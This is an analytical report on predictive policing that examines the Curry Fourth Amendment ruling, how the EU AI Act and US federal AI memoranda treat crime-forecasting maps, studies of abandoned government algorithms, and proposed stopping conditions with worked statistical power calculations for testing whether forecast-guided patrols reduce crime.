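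On appeal the government conceded that the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular, but argued that they did not need one because the gunfire had created an emergency. A panel of the appeals court accepted this argument in 2019, but the full court rejected it by nine votes to six and barred the evidence.

Judge Floyd's majority opinion allows officers to stop people without individual suspicion in some emergencies, but only if they can target the stops narrowly, using specific information about a known crime and a controlled area. In one earlier case, agents who had seen drugs on a docked boat stopped cars on the only paved road from the landing. In another, police had seen a group matching the description of a stabber and his companions enter a nightclub, so they sealed the exits and lined up about 170 men. In Creighton Court, the officers faced an open field with several ways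 out and had no sign that the gunman was in it.

### What a forecast can add to suspicion

The government had also cited recent shootings in the neighborhood, which Floyd called relevant but not specific enough. A person's presence in a high-crime area cannot by itself create reasonable suspicion. Floyd refused to give that presence special weight in an emergency, because doing so would make residents "less worthy of Fourth Amendment protection" based on their address.

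A forecast is very poor evidence against an individual. The station parking lot described earlier had a corrected score of 0.056 thefts a day. If 400 people pass through it daily and each theft has one thief, the chance that a particular visitor is a thief that day is 0.056 divided by 400, or about one in 7,000. A commander may still sensibly send a car to the lot, even though almost everyone there is innocent.

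The place matters much more once someone behaves oddly. Suppose every thief tries several car doors, and one innocent visitor in 10,000 does the same because he forgot where he parked. With 400 visitors a day, an average of 0.056 thieves and 0.04 innocent people try doors each day, so a man who does it is a thief about 58 percent of the time. In a lot with a tenth of the thefts, the figure drops to 12 percent. Courts don't attach a percentage to reasonable suspicion, but they reason in a similar way. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man in a part of Chicago known for heavy drug dealing because he also ran when he saw police, and the neighborhood alone would not have been enough.

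A risk map could improve on the usual testimony, in which an officer tells the judge only that an area has a lot of crime. The map specifies a crime, a place and a period, so a defense lawyer could ask how often its forecasts had come true. In Plainfield, less than half a percent of them had. The type of crime also matters, since a forecast of thefts from cars gives an officer no reason to think a man is carrying a gun.

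Using the software to justify a stop also risks counting the same facts twice. In 2016, seventeen organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a computer's judgment never adds a reason for a stop beyond the facts that produced it. An officer who cites two recent thefts in the lot and adds that the software marked the lot has mostly cited the thefts again. Software that draws on records the officer has never seen may give him new information, but he would have to name those records for a judge to weigh them.

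### The judges' dispute over predictive policing

Floyd's majority opinion doesn't mention software. Judge Wilkinson wrote in dissent that the officers could arrive so quickly because Richmond had adopted predictive policing. In his view, cities that use it accept that officers who are already nearby will reach an emergency sooner but know less about it than officers responding to a detailed report. If the nearby officers then have to wait for a description, he argued, the city loses the benefit of having put them there. He called the ruling a "gut-punch to predictive policing" and feared that police would quietly withdraw from poor neighborhoods.

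To support the practice, he cited a review in which 20 of 25 tests of hot spot policing found significant reductions in crime, and a 21 percent fall in major crime in Richmond from 2005 to 2006. The hot spot tests are good evidence for extra patrols, but they did not examine whether officers need to stop people without suspicion. The Richmond figure covers only a change from one year to the next, with no comparison area.

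Chief Judge Gregory replied that the majority opinion lets police forecast where crime may occur and send officers there. The Constitution limits how those officers treat people when they arrive. He added that residents, including Curry, had pointed the officers toward the likely gunman, but that the officers ignored them and the shooter got away.

Judge Thacker went further and called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large." She cited the end of the Los Angeles program and an inspector general's review that failed to establish whether the program reduced crime. The review only weakly supports her charge, because it never examined the forecast boxes for racial bias. Judge Wynn warned about feedback loops but mainly objected to deciding a constitutional question on social science that judges are poorly equipped to assess. He would leave the policy to elected bodies.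 Wilkinson partly agreed, since he wanted cities to choose their own methods and judges to examine how each city used them.

Gregory is more convincing about what the ruling does. Officers who arrive within thirty-five seconds can still help a wounded man, question witnesses and follow directions from residents. Judge Diaz thought they might also have set up a perimeter and stopped everyone inside it, which would have removed their discretion over whom to stop. He doubted, though, that they could have identified the gunman that way. But the ruling does have a drawback, as Judge Richardson argued in the main dissent. Officers facing a possible active shooter may have to let an armed man walk past because nothing distinguishes him from his neighbors.

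The dispute over forecasting also went well beyond the facts of the case. Two homicides and six shootings were reason enough to send a patrol to Creighton Court without a forecast. Wilkinson cited publications from 2008 and 2013 about Richmond's software, but these were too early to show that a forecast guided this patrol in 2017. *Predictive Policing Technology* (2021), a law review commentary, nevertheless presents *Curry* as a ruling in which the court examined such technology. *Curry* is better read as a ruling about stops in a high-crime neighborhood, which would apply equally if a computer had picked the neighborhood.

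### Why judges seldom see the deployment decision

Driving a police car down a public street is neither a search nor a seizure, so the people it passes have nothing to challenge under the Fourth Amendment. Challenges usually arise when a defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence that police found. A stop that turns up nothing rarely reaches court. The person stopped could sue, but few people do so over a brief, unpleasant stop.

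Even at a hearing, neither side has much reason to bring up the map. The prosecutor doesn't need it if the officer saw enough to justify the stop, and the map cannot justify the stop if he didn't. The defendant may not know it exists. This helps explain why the departments The Markup contacted could not identify an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. In *Curry*, the majority explained the patrol assignment in one sentence, and excluding the revolver did not change where Richmond sent its officers.

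Residents could instead argue that a deployment pattern discriminates by race. But under the federal equal protection guarantee, they generally have to prove that officials intended to discriminate, because unequal results alone are not enough. Intent is hard to prove against a commander who followed a ranking of burglary reports.

Courts elsewhere have sometimes ruled on an entire system. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026), Dutch courts struck down a fraud-detection system called System Risk Indication because it was not transparent or proportionate enough. They also upheld a stop of a vehicle picked out by a number-plate reader, because people rather than the software had made the decisions that mattered. Neither case involved crime forecasts. A police force could still use the second argument to defend patrols based on a risk map, since an analyst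 and a commander review the software's output before officers act on it, but the argument is weaker if the analyst never disagrees with the map.

### Why the European ban leaves places out

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their likely behavior.

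Recital 42, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. It states that authorities should judge people on what they have done, rather than on a prediction drawn from their nationality, debts or place of residence. The recital permits software to support a human assessment of someone police already reasonably suspect on the basis of verifiable facts. It also exempts risk analysis that involves no profiling, such as customs officers using known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers have hidden drugs. A map calculated from burglary reports works in much the same way.

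*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, therefore list place-based crime prediction as out of scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the provision does not ban all crime forecasting. The limits of the ban remain largely untested. It took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities could enforce it from that August. About a year after the guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action.

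The objection in Recital 42 to judging people by where they live applies to an officer who treats everyone on a marked street as a suspect. But the officer makes that judgment, and national rules on stops govern his conduct. The Dutch minister made the same distinction in his answer about checks on individuals.

### Is a risk map high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its five entries for law enforcement cover assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim, using lie detectors, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during criminal investigations. A risk map doesn't fit any of them easily, because it rates squares of 125 by 125 meters rather than people.

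The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) support this reading. They state that the entries on victims, offenders and profiling do not cover the mapping of places. Their examples of software outside the high-risk class include a system that predicts where and when burglaries are likely without linking the prediction to identifiable people, and another that gives neighborhoods "criminality scores." The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a regulator cannot add crime maps just because they seem risky.

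| Software | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Score of a person's risk of offending, based only on profiling | Banned |
| Score of a detained suspect's risk of reoffending, with verified facts | High-risk |
| Score of a person's risk of becoming a victim | High-risk |
| Map based on burglary reports | Neither |
| Map that also counts suspects living nearby | Probably neither, but open to dispute |
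| Software that schedules patrol shifts | Neither |

The fifth row describes the Dutch system, CAS. In one passage, the draft exempts software that does not profile individuals and relies solely on geographical and non-personal data or crowd density. Counting suspects' home addresses uses personal data, at least until someone anonymizes them, so CAS would not clearly qualify. But CAS used the count to evaluate a square and gave no suspect a score, so it probably did not profile anyone. Police could avoid the question by leaving out the suspect count, which would remove one source of feedback but also put the map more clearly beyond the high-risk rules, however it affected patrols.

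Human review does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because the draft classifies systems by their intended purpose. A police force therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an analyst approve each score, and software that ranks places does not become high-risk just because nobody reviews it.

The Commission planned to adopt a final version of the draft guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that even the final version will not bind the courts, and that the EU Court of Justice has the last say. But a court would have to stretch the wording of Annex III considerably to cover a map that uses only crime reports.

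That makes one of David van Weel's answers to the Tweede Kamer in March 2026 misleading. Asked whether he would restrict systems like CAS, the minister said that systems meant to predict offenses or reoffending are high-risk and must meet very strict requirements. A reader would assume that this included crime maps. He may have meant only predictions about people, which he had discussed in the previous sentence, but then he did not answer the question, and he was relying on the Act to explain why the Netherlands needed no further rules. If the Commission's reading holds, the Dutch police could introduce a new map based on crime reports without meeting any of those requirements. They would still have to follow the law on police data and discrimination, and could put the map through the kind of internal review that ended CAS.

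### What the high-risk rules would demand

The rules would apply to a map that did profile people, for example by scoring known burglars and marking the streets around the homes of those with the highest scores, unless the ban already covered it. They are not yet in force. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2, 2026, but amendments delaying them took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new date for systems listed in Annex III as December 2, 2027, about two years after the Dutch police began phasing out CAS. Systems already in use by then may qualify for a grace period, whose scope the amendments clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

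The Act as adopted in 2024 divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A force that builds its own software, as the Dutch police did, is both. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, guard against relying on it too much, and stop it. The Dutch intelligence officers who could not find out how the algorithm reached its predictions were unable to oversee it in this way.

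Under Article 26, the police must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs would help an auditor reconstruct why the software ranked a square third. But because they record what the software did, they don't have to show how long officers stayed in that square or whom they stopped.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the possible harms, and what they will do if those harms occur. This resembles the impact report that Oakland requires, except that no elected body has to vote on it. The public would also see less of it, because police systems go into a non-public section of the EU's register.

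Article 26(5) contains the strongest duty. If the police have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the supervisory authority and suspend its use. They could not keep patrolling from the map while they repaired it, which is what Los Angeles did with PredPol.

However, this duty depends on what the police know. An auditor might find only that nobody had tested a high-risk system for bias, as happened with CAS. A supervisory authority could then argue that the missing test was reason enough to suspend the system, but the police could reply that they had seen no sign of harm.

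The duty to suspend also depends on harm rather than usefulness. The Act takes its definition of risk from product safety law, where the test is whether the harm exceeds what is acceptable for the product's purpose. Proof that a map prevented no crime could therefore make a regulator less willing to tolerate the harm it caused. But without evidence of harm, the police could keep using a map that prevented no crime.

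## Conditions for ending a program, with a worked example

A stopping condition is a result or failure, written down in advance, that obliges a police force to suspend or end a program. The AI Act can oblige police to suspend harmful high-risk software, but not software that merely fails to prevent crime. The US government's rules for its own agencies come closer to covering both cases and offer a partial model for a stopping condition.

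### What the US government requires of its own agencies

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set rules for their use of AI. Its memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists "forecasting crime" among the law enforcement uses that OMB presumes to affect people's rights. The entry does not distinguish forecasts about places from forecasts about people, so it covers risk maps. The EU's list of high-risk uses probably leaves such maps out.

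Before using such software, an agency had to state the expected benefit and how it would measure it, test the software in realistic conditions, and have officials who had not developed it review the results. It was not supposed to use the software if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, or if the tests did not show that the software would deliver them. After that, the agency had to repeat the test at least once a year. It had to stop using the software if it could not reduce the risks to people's rights to an acceptable level, or could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

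In April 2025, OMB's next director replaced these rules with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum kept crime forecasts on the list, which now covers "high-impact" uses. It also kept much of the substance of the earlier rules, including the testing, impact assessments and waivers, as Brookings notes in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An assessment must now compare the expected benefit with what the agency's existing methods achieve. For a risk map, the existing method could be the crime analyst's own map of past crimes.

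Under the 2025 rules, an agency must stop any high-impact use that does not follow the required practices. It must also have a plan for suspending software that is "not performing at an appropriate level," but the agency itself decides what level is appropriate. Vought dropped the instruction to use software only if its benefits outweigh its risks, and replaced the yearly test with "periodic" review.

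An agency can also avoid the rules. They apply only if the software's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and a force could argue that the map is not one if its analyst also uses other information. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. These pilots must let people opt out "when possible," but residents of a street marked on the map have no way to do so.

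The same officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver yearly and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary. But the officer must also promote AI within the agency, which makes them an awkward choice to grant waivers.

Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet risk management requirements for high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Labor Department had paused or discontinued any use that didn't comply. Veterans Affairs, which had 90 high-impact uses in operation, retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Energy Department reclassified two of its uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer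 applied to them. The Justice Department and Homeland Security, which do much of the federal government's policing, had published no update.

That October, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) described a new department directive that partly follows the 2025 memorandum, which still appeared to be in force. The directive lets Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper mass surveillance and predictions of behavior. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the memorandum's limits should still apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule, and that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiration date.

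Both memoranda apply only to federal executive branch agencies, so they do not cover city police. Their definition of an agency excludes even the government of the District of Columbia. OMB also did not require agencies to make the 2024 practices a condition of federal grants, so a city could have received money like Chicago's $3.8 million without adopting them. A city council could still copy the rules into a local ordinance, preferably with waivers that expire and that someone outside the police must approve.

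### Why organizations have abandoned algorithms

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 government systems that officials had paused, canceled or banned. The researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They then interviewed 23 people and studied twelve of the systems in depth, including the two Los Angeles programs and forecasting software that the German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using in 2019. The table gives the most common factors behind the 61 decisions, each of which could have more than one.

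| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Doubts about effectiveness came first, as they did in Kent and the Netherlands. But 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that Redden and colleagues classed as preemptive, many of them on facial recognition. Their search also favored cancellations that attracted attention. A department that quietly cancels a subscription, as Milpitas did, is listed only if someone asks about it, so the figures for protest and media coverage are probably higher than they would be for ordinary police software alone. None of the listed factors is a result that officials had agreed in advance would end the system.

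Because every system in that study was paused, canceled or banned, it cannot show whether protest makes cancellation more likely. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) built timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms, including unsuccessful ones, in fields from hiring to policing. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16.

The timelines shared a pattern in which people discover a harm, gather evidence, publicize it and confront the owner, who then decides whether to shut the algorithm down. These steps can repeat, and the process took anywhere from hours to years, depending partly on how visible the algorithm and the criticism were, and on what regulation applied. Risk maps have low visibility because the people police stop rarely know about them.

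Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases and looked for recurring themes, so their counts do not measure how often campaigns succeed. They also defined abandonment as a response to actual or potential harm, which leaves out programs that ended because officers ignored them. They suspected that owners also had unpublicized reasons for abandonment, such as financial projections. Financial reasons can be hard to separate from concerns about harm, as in Los Angeles, where PredPol ended during a spending freeze and after years of protest.

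An auditor may find problems that neither protesters nor journalists can see. In January 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* introduced a framework with five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls such as access and backups, and ethics. The Court used the framework to examine three government algorithms in detail and found that it could analyze all of them. A risk map could do well under these headings and still prevent no crime, so a police force would need to test the map's results separately.

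### Six stopping conditions

The table lists conditions that a city could adopt before the first patrol. The numbers are examples, and each city would have to choose its own.

| Condition | Evidence that would trigger it | Who should hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable records | An auditor cannot reconstruct last month's maps, or two dosage logs differ by more than 10 percent | Inspector general or audit office |
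| Non-use | Officers make the planned visits to fewer than half the boxes for three months | Police chief, with public notice |
| No measurable benefit | A controlled trial rules out the smallest fall in crime that would justify the program | Elected body, using an independent evaluation |
| Unlawful or unequal effects | A court or regulator finds a violation, or a gap in stops passes an agreed limit | Court or regulator for violations, oversight body for gaps |
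| Cost | The program costs more per crime prevented than a workable alternative | Elected body, before each renewal |
| Loss of public consent | The elected body votes against the program after a public hearing | Elected body |

The first test is whether the records are sound, because the other tests rely on them. Someone outside the police should have the power to suspend patrols over bad records, since a force's claims are hard to disprove when its records are poor. In Los Angeles, the inspector general could not reconcile the two PredPol logs and could only recommend that the department do so. Suspending the patrols would have given the department a reason to reconcile the logs quickly.

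It is much easier to show that officers aren't using a program than to show that it has no benefit. Plainfield could have discovered within a month that officers were visiting almost none of the boxes on the map. A chief can safely hold the power to end a program for lack of use because he has little to gain from paying for software nobody uses, but he should have to publish the reason so that other cities can learn from it.

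The cost test should count the software and the patrols separately. At the Philadelphia trial's rough figure of 170 patrol hours per crime prevented, the officers' time probably costs far more than any software subscription. If the same cars then went to places an analyst picked, canceling the software would save only the subscription.

Public consent is the hardest condition to define. Protesters at a hearing may not speak for the residents of the streets marked on the risk map, and shopkeepers who want more patrols may not either. Surveying those residents would help, but an elected body should be able to end the program without proving that it failed. An expiration date strengthens this power because the program then ends unless a majority votes to renew it.

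### Setting a limit on unequal effects

To judge unequal effects, a city has to decide what to measure and how often. The Baltimore simulation shows how much these choices matter. Semsar and colleagues created its eight settings by combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records with or without residents' reports. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75 percent chance between them. In settings with residents' reports, each crime also had a 40 percent chance of entering the records that way. The software used the updated records to place officers the next day. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

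They measured how unevenly the software spread officers across all neighborhoods, and the gap between the average shares of officers in mainly Black and mainly White neighborhoods. They also divided each neighborhood's share of officers by its share of crime, so a neighborhood with 2 percent of the officers and 1 percent of the crime has a ratio of two. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality grew over the 300 days.

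| What became more unequal | PredPol-style model | Density map, last month's crimes | Density map, a year or more of crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers across all neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black and White neighborhoods' shares of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Black and White neighborhoods' officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Unlike these trends, the average levels favor the PredPol-style model. Over the whole period, it had the smallest racial gap in officers relative to crime in six settings, while the density map with the longer history had the largest in seven. A city that looked only at trends might reject a model it would choose if it compared only the averages. A stopping condition should therefore limit both the size of the gap and its growth.

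A shrinking racial gap is not necessarily a good sign either. In the simulation, gaps narrowed when officers were moving from one group's neighborhoods toward the other's, and Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap could widen again once it passed equality. Accuracy also changed over time. The PredPol-style model detected the largest share of crimes in half the settings on the first day, but by the last day the density map with the longer history did best in six settings. A program that does well in a test before launch should therefore still be tested afterward.

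The simulation gave every neighborhood the same reporting rate, which removes the distortion that uneven reporting caused in the Bogotá simulation. It also counted officers rather than stops. Its figures cannot serve as limits for a real city, but a force could run the same kind of simulation on its own records before sending out any patrols, as the researchers recommend. Once patrols begin, the force should compare stops and searches in the boxes the software marked with those in similar places it did not mark.

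### How much crime a test of benefit needs

Suppose a force will keep its program only if the patrols reduce crime by at least 7.4 percent, the reduction researchers estimated in the Los Angeles trial. It randomly assigns some districts to forecast-guided patrols and the same number to a comparison group.

The simplest assumption is that crimes occur independently at a steady rate, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. If the comparison group has an average of N crimes and the patrols cut crime by a fraction d, the expected difference between the groups is dN, with a standard deviation of √(N × (2 − d)).

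Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that does not exist, and want an 80 percent chance, called power, of finding one that does. To achieve both, the expected difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − d) / d²

With d = 0.074, each group needs 7.84 × 1.926 / 0.005476, or about 2,760 expected crimes. A district with 400 such crimes a year would need to be compared with a similar district for about seven years. Alternatively, seven districts could use the forecasts for one year while seven others did not.

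| Fall in crime to detect | Expected crimes needed in each group | Years with one 400-crime district in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 | 15 |
| 7.4% | 2,760 | 7 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 4 |
| 20% | 350 | 1 |
| 30% | 150 | under half a year |

Plainfield is about the size of the district in this example. Its police recorded 336 crimes of the forecast types in 297 days, or about 413 a year. If the city had tested the software alone by alternating days with and without forecasts, both groups of days would have had to come from the same streets. The test would have taken more than thirteen years, and the vendor would have replaced the software long before it ended.

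Even these figures are too low, because crimes cluster. If each crime sets off an average of 0.3 more, as in the earlier example of PredPol's formula, the variance of the counts over a long period is about 1 / (1 − 0.3)², or two, times the Poisson figure. The force then needs about twice as many crimes. Districts also change for unrelated reasons. The standard error in the Shreveport trial was about two and a half times what Poisson counts alone would produce, which would multiply the required number of crimes by about six.

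Suppose the fourteen districts complete the one-year trial and the comparison group records 2,800 crimes. If the patrolled group records 2,744, crime is 2 percent lower there, and the 95 percent range runs from a 7 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. That rules out the 7.4 percent fall the force wanted, so the program ends. If the patrolled group records 2,688, the estimated fall is 4 percent, and the range runs from a 9 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. This range includes both the force's goal and no effect, so the force needs a rule for what happens next.

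### Who has to prove what

One possible rule is to end a program unless the police show that it has a benefit. The best argument for this rule is that the police control the evidence, since they hold the maps and patrol logs and only they can assign patrols at random. If critics have to prove harm, poor records make a program harder to end. The Dutch police used CAS for ten years without establishing what it added, and nothing forced them to find out. Meanwhile, residents of the marked streets face the stops and searches, usually without having agreed to the program. OMB took this position in 2024, when it told agencies not to use such software unless tests showed that it would deliver its benefits.

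The opposite rule is to continue a program unless someone shows that it causes harm. Its supporters can point to the arithmetic above. In a district with 400 crimes a year, a 7.4 percent fall would mean about 30 fewer victims, but a one-year comparison with one similar district would have only about a 19 percent chance of detecting it. A small city that required proof of a reduction would therefore cancel a program this useful about four times in five. The victims the city failed to protect would often live on the same streets as the people the patrols burden.

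Police still have to choose where to patrol after a program ends, so ending it does not make policing neutral. In simulations of Baltimore, replacing the PredPol-style model with the longer-history density map would have increased the average racial gap in most settings. The R Street Institute, which sees promise in forecasting, still wants police to confirm that the tools work and to add safeguards.

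Much of this second case supports the patrols more than the software. After an inconclusive trial, a city can keep patrolling high-crime places without the forecasts. If an analyst can map those places, it is reasonable to require the software's supporters to show that it does better than the analyst's map, including on unequal effects. This rule would still be unfair to small cities that had to produce the proof alone. Under the Poisson assumption, fourteen cities like Plainfield could together run the necessary trial in a year, but a state agency or research funder would probably have to organize it.
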